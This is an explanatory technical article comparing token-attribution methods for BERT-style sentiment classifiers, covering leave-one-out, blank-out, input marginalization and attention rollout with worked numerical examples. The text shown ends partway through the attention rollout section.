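# Comparing token-attribution methods for BERT-style encoders: leave-one-out, blank-out, attention rollout and layer-wise relevance propagation

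## What does it mean to attribute a BERT prediction to its tokens?

Token attribution techniques explain a language model's output by giving each token of the input (a word or piece of a word) a number for its part in one prediction. Much of the research concerns BERT, a neural network that turns a text into vectors, with each position drawing on the words to its left and right. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes training the network on books and Wikipedia, mainly to fill in hidden words. The paper then shows that adding one output layer and a short second round of training, called fine-tuning, turns the network into a classifier.

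Four attribution methods for BERT-style classifiers are leave-one-out, which removes a token and records how the output changes; blank-out, which replaces the token with a placeholder instead; attention rollout, which multiplies the network's attention matrices; and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network. These methods often rank the tokens of the same sentence differently, partly because "importance" can refer to several quantities. Distinguishing these quantities requires some knowledge of how BERT computes a score from a sentence.

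### From a review to a score

Suppose a BERT-base model fine-tuned to label film reviews as negative or positive is given the review "a flightless comedy". Models for this task are often trained on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that human annotators labeled by sentiment. BERT-base reached 93.5% accuracy on the SST-2 test set in Devlin and colleagues' evaluation.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. "Flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash signs show that the piece continues a word. The tokenizer also adds the special tokens [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end, so the model receives six tokens: [CLS], "a", "flight", "##less", "comedy", [SEP]. Each token enters the network as a vector of 768 numbers. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for its segment,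 which matters only when the input is a pair of texts.

The six vectors pass through 12 layers of identical design, each with its own weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, the Transformer, for machine translation, and BERT keeps the encoder half almost unchanged. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately.

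Attention runs in 12 parallel heads. In one head, the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ produces a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K + b_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V + b_V$$

The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ and converts the results into attention weights with a softmax, a function that makes numbers positive and scales them to add up to 1:

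$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64}\right)}{\sum_{m} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64}\right)}$$

Its output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ form the head's attention matrix, which here has six rows and six columns, and each row adds up to 1. Suppose that at the [CLS] position the scaled products of query and key are 2 for "##less", 1 for "flight" and for "comedy", and 0 for the other three tokens. The softmax gives "##less" a weight of about 0.47, "flight" and "comedy" 0.17 each, and the others 0.06 each. The head's output at the [CLS] position is then 0.47 times the value of "##less", plus 0.17 times the value of "flight", and so on.

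The layer joins the outputs of the 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by another learned matrix and adds the result to the vector that entered the attention part. This addition is the residual connection. Because of it, the old vector travels onward and attention only amends it. LayerNorm comes next: it brings the 768 numbers at each position to a common mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. The feed-forward network (FFN) expands each vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a smooth nonlinear function called GELU and shrinks the result back to 768. A second residual sum and a second LayerNorm finish the layer. With $x'_i$ for the vector that leaves it, the whole layer is:

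$$u_i = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(x_i + \mathrm{Attention}(x)_i\right), \qquad x'_i = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(u_i + \mathrm{FFN}(u_i)\right)$$

After layer 12, the classifier uses only the vector at the [CLS] position, which Devlin and colleagues call $C$. The classifier multiplies $C$ by $W$, a small matrix learned during fine-tuning with one row per class, to get one number per class, called a logit. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. If the review gets a logit of 3 for negative and −1 for positive, the model predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.98.

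### Why a vector no longer stands for its token

The classifier does not use the other five vectors that leave layer 12. Any information from "##less" that affected the prediction must have reached the [CLS] position through attention, either directly or through another position that had already received some of it. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) uses the term "context mixing" for the way information from surrounding tokens can enter any token's vector at each layer.

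In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much BERT mixes information across tokens. They ran 408 examples from a paraphrase corpus, averaging 58 tokens each, through pre-trained BERT-base. For every position and layer, they computed how strongly the vector responds to a small change in each input token. The position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% of that response after layer 1, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, about 30% of the vectors responded more to some other token than to their own. These shares are only rough estimates of the mixing, because gradients measure sensitivity to small changes rather than everything a token supplied, and the model was not fine-tuned.

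Even so, the original token remains recognisable. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from last-layer vectors back to input vectors, and for 93% of tokens the nearest input vector in the sentence was the right one. The two findings are compatible because a distinctive trace is enough to pick one token out of 58 candidates, and 10.7% is still about six times each token's share in an even blend of 58.

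This matters for attribution because attention weights in the upper layers connect vectors that each mix information from several tokens. A large weight from [CLS] to the fourth position in layer 12 means that [CLS] drew on the vector at that position, which by then contains information from "flight", "comedy" and the other tokens as well as "##less". In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout to address this problem by tracing attention back to the input tokens.

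### Attribution scores and their targets

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues give a general definition of attribution in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). A network maps an input $x$ to several outputs $S_1(x), \dots, S_C(x)$. For a chosen output $S_c$, an attribution method assigns each input feature $i$ a number $R_i^c$ for its contribution to $S_c(x)$. With BERT, the features of interest are tokens, $R_i^c$ is the attribution score of token $i$, and $S_c(x)$ is the target score. Each token enters BERT as 768 numbers, so methods that work on single numbers yield 768 scores per token, which the researcher has to combine into one.

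Attribution results depend on the target, such as a logit or a probability, which has to be chosen before any method runs. Suppose that removing a token lowers the negative logit by 1 and doesn't change the positive logit. If the negative logit starts at 3 and the positive at −1, the probability of "negative" drops from 0.98 to 0.95. If they start at 1 and 0, it drops from 0.73 to 0.50, which is about eight times as large a change for the same change in the logit. A removal that lowers both logits by 1 doesn't change the probability at all.

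Published comparisons differ in which model output they attribute to the tokens. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measures leave-one-out on the logit of the predicted class. Abnar and Zuidema measured blank-out on the probability of the correct class, and *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (Wu and Ong, 2021) also defines its relevance scores for a class probability. A difference between two papers' results can therefore come from the choice of output as well as from the method.

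The predicted class and the correct class differ only when the classifier is wrong. In that case, scores for the predicted class help to explain the error, while scores for the correct class show which tokens supported the correct answer. The logit of the predicted class is the more natural choice for explaining what a model did rather than what it should have done, although Ancona and colleagues describe the correct class as the usual target. Attention rollout doesn't require this choice, because the attention matrices are the same for every class.

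Scores also differ in whether they carry a sign. In the example, "##less" might add 2.5 to the negative logit while "comedy" subtracts 0.8, so a signed method would give "##less" a positive score and "comedy" a negative one. Ancona and colleagues left a method that takes absolute values out of their comparison because absolute values don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Wu and Ong combined the numbers for each token into an unsigned score, using the vector's length for gradient methods and the sum of absolute values for LRP. Rollout scores can't be negative because they come from products of attention weights.

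### Three meanings of importance

Attributing a prediction to its tokens can mean several things. Leave-one-out and blank-out directly measure what changes when a token is absent. Attention rollout estimates how much attention reaches each token from the [CLS] position across all 12 layers. LRP divides the target score into a share for each token, and these shares ideally add up to the whole score.

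If a model's score is a plain sum of one term per token, removing a token subtracts exactly that token's share of the score. You et al. point out that LRP and leave-one-out coincide in purely linear networks for this reason. BERT is not linear, because the softmax, GELU and LayerNorm all make the effect of one token depend on the others.

When words are redundant, the effect of removing a token can differ greatly from its share of the prediction. Suppose the review "dull and lifeless" gets a logit of 3 for the negative class, either adjective alone would be enough for the full 3, and the logit would be 0 with neither. Leave-one-out gives each adjective a score of 0, because removing just one changes nothing. A method that must distribute the 3 among the tokens can't give them all 0, and might give each adjective 1.5. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things, but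 it would be wrong to conclude from the zeros that the model ignored both adjectives.

A token's attention weight can differ from both of the other quantities. In the head described earlier, "##less" had a weight of 0.47, but the head passes on the weight times the value vector. If that vector is close to zero, the token contributes almost nothing to the head's output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) makes this objection to analyses that use attention weights alone and proposes measuring the length of the weighted, transformed vector instead. Attention weights also don't measure the effect of the feed-forward networks and the classifier's matrix $W$, which act on the information after the head passes it on.

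You et al. judge the other methods against leave-one-out. This is reasonable because leave-one-out scores depend only on the network's outputs, not on how the computation is written. They therefore also grade methods designed to measure attention, or each token's share of the prediction, on how well they predict the effect of removing a token.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Attribution scores can look right and still misdescribe the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that researchers often conflate: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A heat map of "a flightless comedy" with "##less" in the darkest colour is plausible, because an English speaker would point to the same place.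 It is faithful only if the network relied most on that token, and the network may instead have relied on "comedy" or on something no reader would think of.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge trusts a false account of how the model reached its prediction, which they suggest may be the worst case of all. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking heat maps would accompany the correct predictions, but the highlighted tokens would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

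From this they conclude that human judgement of explanations should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Wu and Ong chose sentiment analysis partly because people have strong intuitions about it, and they observed that LRP highlighted words with strong emotional meaning. By this rule, that observation is evidence only of LRP's plausibility. They also deleted the highest-scoring words and tracked the model's accuracy, which tests faithfulness more directly.

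These tests are still indirect, because nobody can observe the reasoning process and compare the scores with it. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions and reach conclusions that can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg find that heat maps assume, among other things, that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Even the phrase "dull and lifeless" violates this assumption. They expect no method to be strictly faithful on every input and recommend asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs.

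## How do leave-one-out and blank-out score a token?

Leave-one-out (LOO) and blank-out score a token by running the classifier on the original input and on a copy without the token, then comparing the two target scores. If $f(x)$ is the target score for the input $x$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token $i$, the attribution score of token $i$ is:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

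A token's score is positive if the target score drops without the token and negative if it rises. Each method gives a token the same score in any two networks that compute the same function, a property called implementation invariance.

The formula doesn't define $x_{\setminus i}$. BERT has no input that means "this sentence with one word unknown", so researchers have to either delete or hide the token (leave-one-out) or replace it with a placeholder (blank-out). A common placeholder is [UNK], which BERT's tokenizer uses for text it can't build from its vocabulary.

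### The procedure and its cost

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on the full input, choose the class to explain and record its score.
2. For each token except [CLS] and [SEP], run the classifier on the input without that token. Record the score of the same class, even if the prediction has changed.
3. Subtract each of these scores from the original one.

For the review "a flightless comedy", suppose the logit for the negative class is 3.0 on the full input, 2.9 without "a", 2.2 without "flight", 0.5 without "##less" and 3.8 without "comedy". Subtracting each of the last four values from 3.0 gives attribution scores of 0.1, 0.8, 2.5 and −0.8. They add up to 2.6 rather than 3.0 because the procedure does not enforce conservation, which would require the scores to sum to the full-input logit.

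Harbecke and Alt (2020) prove in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* that if the target is a probability, conservation can't hold for every class at once. The class probabilities add up to 1 both before and after a removal, so each token's scores sum to 0 across all classes, and the total over all tokens is also 0. Conservation would require the tokens' scores for each class to add up to that class's probability, which would make the same total 1. The proof doesn't apply to logits, because a removal can lower every logit at once.

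The researcher also chooses the unit to remove, such as a word piece or a whole word. Removing only "##less" changes the review to "a flight comedy", a complete but different phrase. To score the whole word "flightless", the researcher removes both of its pieces in the same run.

An input of $n$ tokens requires $n + 1$ forward passes, or runs of the network from input to output. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) uses film reviews from SST-2, which average about 20 tokens, and reading-comprehension passages from MultiRC, which average about 299. One explanation therefore takes about 21 passes for a review and 300 for a passage. You and colleagues call this much computation prohibitive for modern deep models. It is manageable for a few sentences and a model the size of BERT-base, since the copies of the input can run as a batch, but it grows quickly with larger models, longer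 texts and whole datasets.

### Where the methods come from

Harbecke and Alt take the formula from a 2008 paper by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. For neural language models, the usual reference is *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016). This paper, which predates BERT, erases parts of a network's representations, such as single dimensions of a word's vector, hidden units or whole words, and measures the effect on the log-likelihood of the correct label.

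Li and colleagues divided the effect by the original log-likelihood. In sentiment classifiers built from recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, "masterpiece" had an average importance of 104 in a bidirectional LSTM and 3.3 in a simpler network. They interpret such gaps as a sign that the LSTM is more sensitive to sentiment words. The division may explain part of the gap, because a nearly certain prediction has a log-likelihood close to 0, and dividing by it makes any change look large. The plain difference $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$ avoids this problem.

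They also used negative scores to find the causes of errors. The word "revelatory" scored −0.90 in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which annotators had labelled negative. Removing the word improved the classifier's prediction, which suggests that the classifier did not account for how "but" makes the praise secondary to the complaint.

The name "blank-out" comes from Abnar and Zuidema, who replaced each token in turn with [UNK] to obtain reference scores for attention rollout.

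### What each removal does inside BERT

**Deletion** removes the token before BERT looks up any vectors, so every later token moves forward one place. In "a flightless comedy", deleting "##less" moves "comedy" from the fifth position to the fourth, and BERT adds a different position vector to it. The score of "##less" therefore includes the effects of both losing the token and renumbering the later ones. Deleting an earlier word renumbers more of the sentence, and deleting the last word moves only [SEP].

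**The attention mask** is a list of ones and zeros, one for each token, that BERT normally uses to ignore padding. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, introduced it as a way of removing tokens for explanations. Setting the entry for token $t$ to 0 excludes the token from the softmax in every head of every layer:

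$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64}\right)}{\sum_{m \neq t} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64}\right)} \qquad (j \neq t)$$

The remaining weights still have to add up to 1, so they grow. In the first layer, where the queries and keys haven't changed yet, each remaining weight is its old value divided by $1 - \alpha_{it}$. In the head described earlier, hiding "##less" removes its weight of 0.47, so "flight" and "comedy" rise from 0.17 to 0.32 each and the others from 0.06 to 0.12. From the second layer on, the vectors differ too.

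When a token is hidden, the other tokens keep their positions. The model still computes vectors at the hidden position, but no other position can attend to them, and the classifier uses only the vector at [CLS]. Hiding a token therefore has exactly the same effect on the classifier's output as deleting it without renumbering the rest.

This equivalence holds only if the mask applies from the first layer. A shortcut that takes less compute is to encode the full sentence and hide the token's position afterwards, but by then the other tokens' vectors already contain information from it. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compares this shortcut with real deletion in a system that predicts sentiment from text, audio and video. In 728 comparisons, each for the most influential word of an utterance, the two methods agreed moderately on the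 predicted intensity and only weakly on the class probability. Some of the disagreement comes from shifted positions and from changes elsewhere in the system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the leftover information. The paper nevertheless warns against presenting the shortcut's results as the effect of a word being unavailable.

A **placeholder** such as [MASK], [UNK] or [PAD] replaces the original token, so the sentence keeps its length. BERT adds the usual position vector to the placeholder's learned vector. The placeholder therefore has its own query, key and value, receives attention and passes information to other positions. The score measures the difference between the original token and the placeholder.

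The placeholder [MASK] marks hidden words in BERT's pre-training, but fine-tuning a classifier doesn't normally involve it. [PAD] fills up short sequences in a batch, and the attention mask normally hides it, so a [PAD] that receives attention is an unusual input. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) tested [PAD] and [UNK] as placeholders but ruled out [MASK] because it never appears during the target classifier's training.

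**A zero vector** in place of the token's vector still receives attention, although it seems the closest option to "nothing". If a head's learned biases are also zero, the blanked token's key is zero, and so is its product with any query. The softmax turns this 0 into a positive weight, because $\exp(0) = 1$. In the example head, "##less" would still receive a weight of 0.11. In practice the biases aren't zero, and the position vector remains if the researcher zeroes only the token's own vector. Whether or not the position vector remains, the network receives a vector that never occurred in training.

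*What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) uses a gradual version of blank-out, multiplying each token's vector by a number between 0 and 1. This did not always work with Transformers whose classifier averages the vectors at all positions instead of using [CLS] alone. There, a blanked position still enters the average.

Authors use the names of these methods loosely. The "zero" in Kim and colleagues' "zero erasure" refers to entry zero in BERT's vocabulary, the [PAD] token, not to a zero vector. "Leave-one-out" covers three operations in Pham and colleagues' paper and a fourth in You and colleagues' paper.

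| Work | Name | What happens to the token |
|---|---|---|
| Abnar and Zuidema | blank-out | [UNK] replaces it |
| Kim and colleagues | zero erasure | [PAD] replaces it |
| Pham and colleagues | LOO-zero | [PAD] replaces it |
| Pham and colleagues | LOO-unk | [UNK] replaces it |
| Pham and colleagues | LOO-empty | It disappears and later tokens move up |
| You and colleagues | leave-one-out | The attention mask hides it |
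| Hase and colleagues | Slice Out | It disappears and later tokens move up |

A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the authors state the removal operation as well as the method's name.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A review with a missing word or a [PAD] in the middle is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from the classifier's training data. Kim and colleagues argue that this inflates the scores of unimportant tokens, because networks tend to give lower probabilities to unfamiliar inputs. In one of their examples, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with [PAD] lowers the probability to 0.890, so the comma gets a score of 0.089.

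Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that labels every ungrammatical sentence negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" positive, but removing almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical and changes the prediction to negative, so almost every word gets a high score. Removing a word from a negative review leaves the prediction negative, so every word scores about 0. These scores reflect how the classifier responds to broken grammar and give little information about which words carried the sentiment.

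Hase and colleagues object that leave-one-out and blank-out scores mislead people. People expect an attribution score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs that training never covered, the prediction also depends on the random initial weights and on the designer's settings. Hase and colleagues reject another common objection, that nobody can tell whether a drop in the model's score comes from the lost information or from the strangeness of the input. They argue that for a single trained model there is no ambiguity, because changing the tokens is what changed the prediction.

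They illustrate this with a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Replacing the only word in the input with [MASK] always leaves the same input, so each word's score is $f(\text{word}) - f(\text{[MASK]})$. Fine-tuning provides no data for learning $f(\text{[MASK]})$. Two models trained from different random starts might both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but give [MASK] probabilities of 0.90 and 0.20. "Superb" would then score 0.05 in the first model and 0.75 in the second. The ranking of the dictionary words would stay the same, because all scores within a model contain the same constant. In full sentences, removing each word leaves a different input, so the ranking can change too.

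Hase and colleagues also measured how much each of five removal operations reduces accuracy. They trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a variant of BERT, with ten random seeds on SST-2 and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, using the same tokens for every operation so that differences in accuracy come from the operation itself.

The attention mask and [MASK] worked best. With BERT, the better of the two kept accuracy up to 2.42 points higher on SST-2, and up to 1.61 points higher on SNLI, than the best of the other operations. On SST-2, zero vectors did up to 10.45 points worse than [MASK] with BERT, and deletion did up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask with RoBERTa. The good result for [MASK] counts against Kim and colleagues' decision to rule it out, and suggests that pretraining left BERT able to handle it.

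These tests, however, removed at least a fifth of the tokens, whereas leave-one-out removes one. Pham and colleagues found that deleting a single token lowered the accuracy of BERT classifiers by 3.52 points on film reviews, 4.92 on sentence pairs and 1.10 on the long MultiRC passages. They conclude that single-token deletion does little harm and question the need for more realistic inputs. Most predictions survived a deletion in their tests, but an attribution score depends on the exact logit or probability, which can change considerably without changing the predicted class. For example, the comma's score of 0.089 in Kim and colleagues' review would not show up as a loss of accuracy.

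One remedy is to include damaged inputs in training. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training example with most of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but it raised accuracy on damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal operations. The remedy suits a classifier that hasn't been trained yet. Retraining a classifier already in use produces a new model, whose token scores may not apply to the old one.

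Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a cheaper correction that leaves the model as it is. They study "missingness bias", a systematic shift of predictions towards some classes when parts of the input are missing. They measure it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the classes predicted on damaged inputs and on complete ones:

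$$\text{bias} = \sum_c P_{\text{damaged}}(c) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{damaged}}(c)}{P_{\text{complete}}(c)}$$

If a classifier labels 50% of complete reviews negative but 70% of damaged ones, the bias is about 0.08. The correction replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$. Sridhar and colleagues fit the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that predictions on damaged inputs match the model's predictions on complete ones. They recommend a separate fit for each share of missing features, since the bias grows with that share.

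The correction reduced the bias on medical images, tables and exam questions. The language tests replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS" and used Llama-3.1-8B, a generative model, so how much the correction would help BERT classifiers is unknown. Part of the correction may make little difference for leave-one-out on a logit, because adding a constant to the logits of the damaged inputs changes every token's score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

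### Replacing a word with likely alternatives

Another way to keep the input realistic is to put real words in the gap. Harbecke and Alt call their version OLM, for occlusion and language modeling. A language model, in their case BERT-base, reads the sentence with one word hidden and suggests words that fit. The classifier scores the sentence with each suggestion, and the average of these scores stands in for $f(x_{\setminus i})$:

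$$a_i = f(x) - \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{\setminus i}) \, f(x_{i \to w})$$

Here $p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})$ is the probability of word $w$ in the gap, and $x_{i \to w}$ is the sentence with $w$ in place of the original word. Harbecke and Alt approximate the sum with 100 random samples per word.

The main example for OLM is the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a RoBERTa classifier correctly labels negative. The sampled replacements for "forced" included "cold" and "old", which left the probability of the negative class at about 1, and "warm" and "beautiful", which lowered it to below 0.001. OLM therefore gives "forced" a high score. Deletion and [UNK] do not, presumably because the rest of the sentence is still negative without it.

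Harbecke and Alt measured how far OLM departs from plain occlusion by computing the Pearson correlation between the methods' scores within each sentence and averaging it over the development sets of three tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect linear agreement.

| Task | OLM and deletion | OLM and [UNK] |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive or negative?) | 0.52 | 0.47 |
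| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Even at the highest correlation, the methods can rank many tokens differently. The correlations for CoLA are probably low because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, which is what the classifier detects, while replacing it with a suggested word usually keeps the sentence grammatical. The correlations don't show which method is right, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that no general evaluation for explanations exists.

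Kim and colleagues developed almost the same method in the same year under the name input marginalization. They weight all plausible words by the probability BERT assigns them, instead of drawing samples. Using the full vocabulary would require more than 30,000 classifier runs per token, so they drop words with a probability below 0.00001. Pham and colleagues reached the same conclusions with only the ten most likely words, which requires ten runs per token.

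Kim and colleagues report that words that annotators tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with their method and 0.175 with [PAD]. The lower score agrees with human judgement about which words matter, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction it is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Pham and colleagues identify a flaw in the method. The likely words for a gap include the original word itself. If the language model gives the original a probability of $p$, and $\bar{f}$ is the average score with the other words, weighted by their probabilities, the formula simplifies to:

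$$a_i = f(x) - \left[\, p \, f(x) + (1 - p) \, \bar{f} \,\right] = (1 - p)\left(f(x) - \bar{f}\right)$$

Input marginalization gives a predictable word a score near 0, however the classifier uses it. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so the word's score can't exceed about 0.02 if the target is a class probability. When Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer three times, the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" in another example stayed near 0. Such words are common. BERT correctly predicted the hidden word in 49% of cases on film reviews and in 65% on MultiRC. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalization improves on simple deletion in tests meant to favour neither.

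Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score should measure. Harbecke and Alt describe their score as the value of the information a word adds for the model. In "hot air balloons", the other words make "hot" almost certain, so the word adds almost no information and a score near 0 is correct. But the classifier may still rely heavily on the vector for "hot", and a score near 0 would then be misleading about that reliance. Hiding the token with the attention mask comes closer to testing it, although the resulting input is less natural.

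*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea beyond classifiers. It scores a prompt token by the log-ratio between the probability of a response given the full prompt and the response's probability when that token could be any word in the vocabulary. The token's position stays in place, so the prompt doesn't become shorter.

### Redundant words and words that matter only together

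Removing one token at a time can't reveal how tokens depend on each other. The table below gives invented logits for two reviews. In "a tedious, charmless film", either adjective alone makes the review negative. In "a must see", "must" and "see" make the review positive only in combination.

| Input | "a tedious, charmless film": negative logit | "a must see": positive logit |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 3.0 | 3.0 |
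| Without "tedious" / "must" | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Without "charmless" / "see" | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Without both words | −0.5 | 0.0 |

Leave-one-out gives "tedious" a score of 0.1 and "charmless" 0.2, but removing both words lowers the negative logit by 3.5. If the positive logit stays at 0.5, the classifier still predicts "negative" when either word is removed alone, but predicts "positive" when both are removed.

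In the other review, "must" and "see" each score 3.0, so their scores total 6.0, although the whole logit is only 3.0. Removing either word breaks the combination, so the method counts the same contribution twice. You et al. give the example of the function $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4. The output is 24, and setting any input to 0 reduces it to 0, so each input scores 24 and the scores total 72.

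Comparing the joint effect with the separate effects distinguishes the two situations. If $a_{ij}$ is the change in the target score when tokens $i$ and $j$ are both missing, their interaction is:

$$I_{ij} = a_{ij} - a_i - a_j$$

For "tedious" and "charmless", the interaction is 3.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 3.2, and a positive value indicates redundancy. For "must" and "see", it is 3.0 − 3.0 − 3.0 = −3.0, and a negative value indicates that each word's effect depends on the other. In a purely additive model, every interaction is 0.

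Redundancy is probably more common in long texts, which often repeat their evidence. Harbecke and Alt expect classifiers of longer inputs to react little to the loss of one word, and the drop of only 1.10 points on the MultiRC passages fits this. Small leave-one-out scores throughout a long document may therefore mean that it contains plenty of evidence for the prediction.

Measuring interactions takes a lot of computation because a review of 20 tokens has 190 pairs and a passage of 299 tokens has 44,551, before counting larger groups. Kim and colleagues extended input marginalization to pairs, but this squares the number of replacements. Li and colleagues instead trained a reinforcement-learning model to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the prediction. For "a tedious, charmless film", that set would be the two adjectives.

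Hase and colleagues search for influential sets of tokens using parallel local search, which starts from ten random sets, tries neighbouring sets and keeps a change only when it improves the objective. They typically allowed 1,000 passes through the network for each explanation.

Larger removals also make the input less natural. On film reviews, Pham and colleagues found that deleting about half of the words lowered accuracy by 16.38 points, while deleting a single token lowered it by 3.52. A joint score for many tokens captures redundancy that single removals miss, but more of that score may come from the classifier's response to unfamiliar input.

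## How does attention rollout score a token?

Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all the layers and uses the [CLS] row of the product as the attribution scores. Unlike leave-one-out and blank-out, it doesn't change the input, and it needs only the attention weights from one run of the classifier.

Abnar and Zuidema developed the method on a small six-layer Transformer trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular because "key" is singular. The model was right 96% of the time, but its attention weights above the third layer were almost uniform and did not show which word had determined the prediction. They suggest that the vectors at different positions carry similar information in those layers. Rollout therefore traces the weights back through the lower layers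 to the input tokens.

### From attention matrices to scores

For a network with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, the calculation has four steps:

1. In each layer $l$, average the attention matrices of the heads: $\bar{A}_l = \frac{1}{H} \sum_h A_{l,h}$.
2. Mix the average half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere: $\hat{A}_l = 0.5\,\bar{A}_l + 0.5\,I$.
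3. Multiply the results from the first layer to the last, placing each new layer on the left: $R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1$.
4. Read the [CLS] row of $R$. Its entry for token $j$ is that token's attribution score.

The second step represents the residual connection, which carries each position's old vector past the attention part. If the rows of $V_l$ are the vectors that enter layer $l$, attention and the residual connection together give:

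$$V_{l+1} = V_l + \bar{A}_l V_l = (\bar{A}_l + I)\,V_l$$

Each row of $\bar{A}_l + I$ adds up to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema divide the matrix by 2. The weight of 0.5 comes from this division, not from an estimate of how much the residual connection contributes in a real network.

Suppose a two-layer classifier reads the tokens [CLS], "good" and "film", in that order. The averaged attention matrix of layer 1, and the same matrix after mixing with the identity, are:

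$$\bar{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.7 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.35 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 2, the scores depend only on the [CLS] row, which is (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) before mixing and (0.7, 0.05, 0.25) after. Multiplying this row by $\hat{A}_1$ gives rollout scores of 0.435 for [CLS], 0.3425 for "good" and 0.2225 for "film".

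The last layer's attention weights alone would rank "film" (0.5) above "good" (0.1). Rollout ranks "good" higher because layer 1 moves information from "good" to the other two positions. When [CLS] attends to the third position in layer 2, it receives a vector that comes partly from "good".

Each score is a sum over paths from [CLS] in the last layer down to the token. The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it, and with two layers there is one path through each position in the middle:

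| Position in the middle | Path to "good" | Path to "film" |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| "good" | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 |
| "film" | 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875 | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 |
| Total | 0.3425 | 0.2225 |

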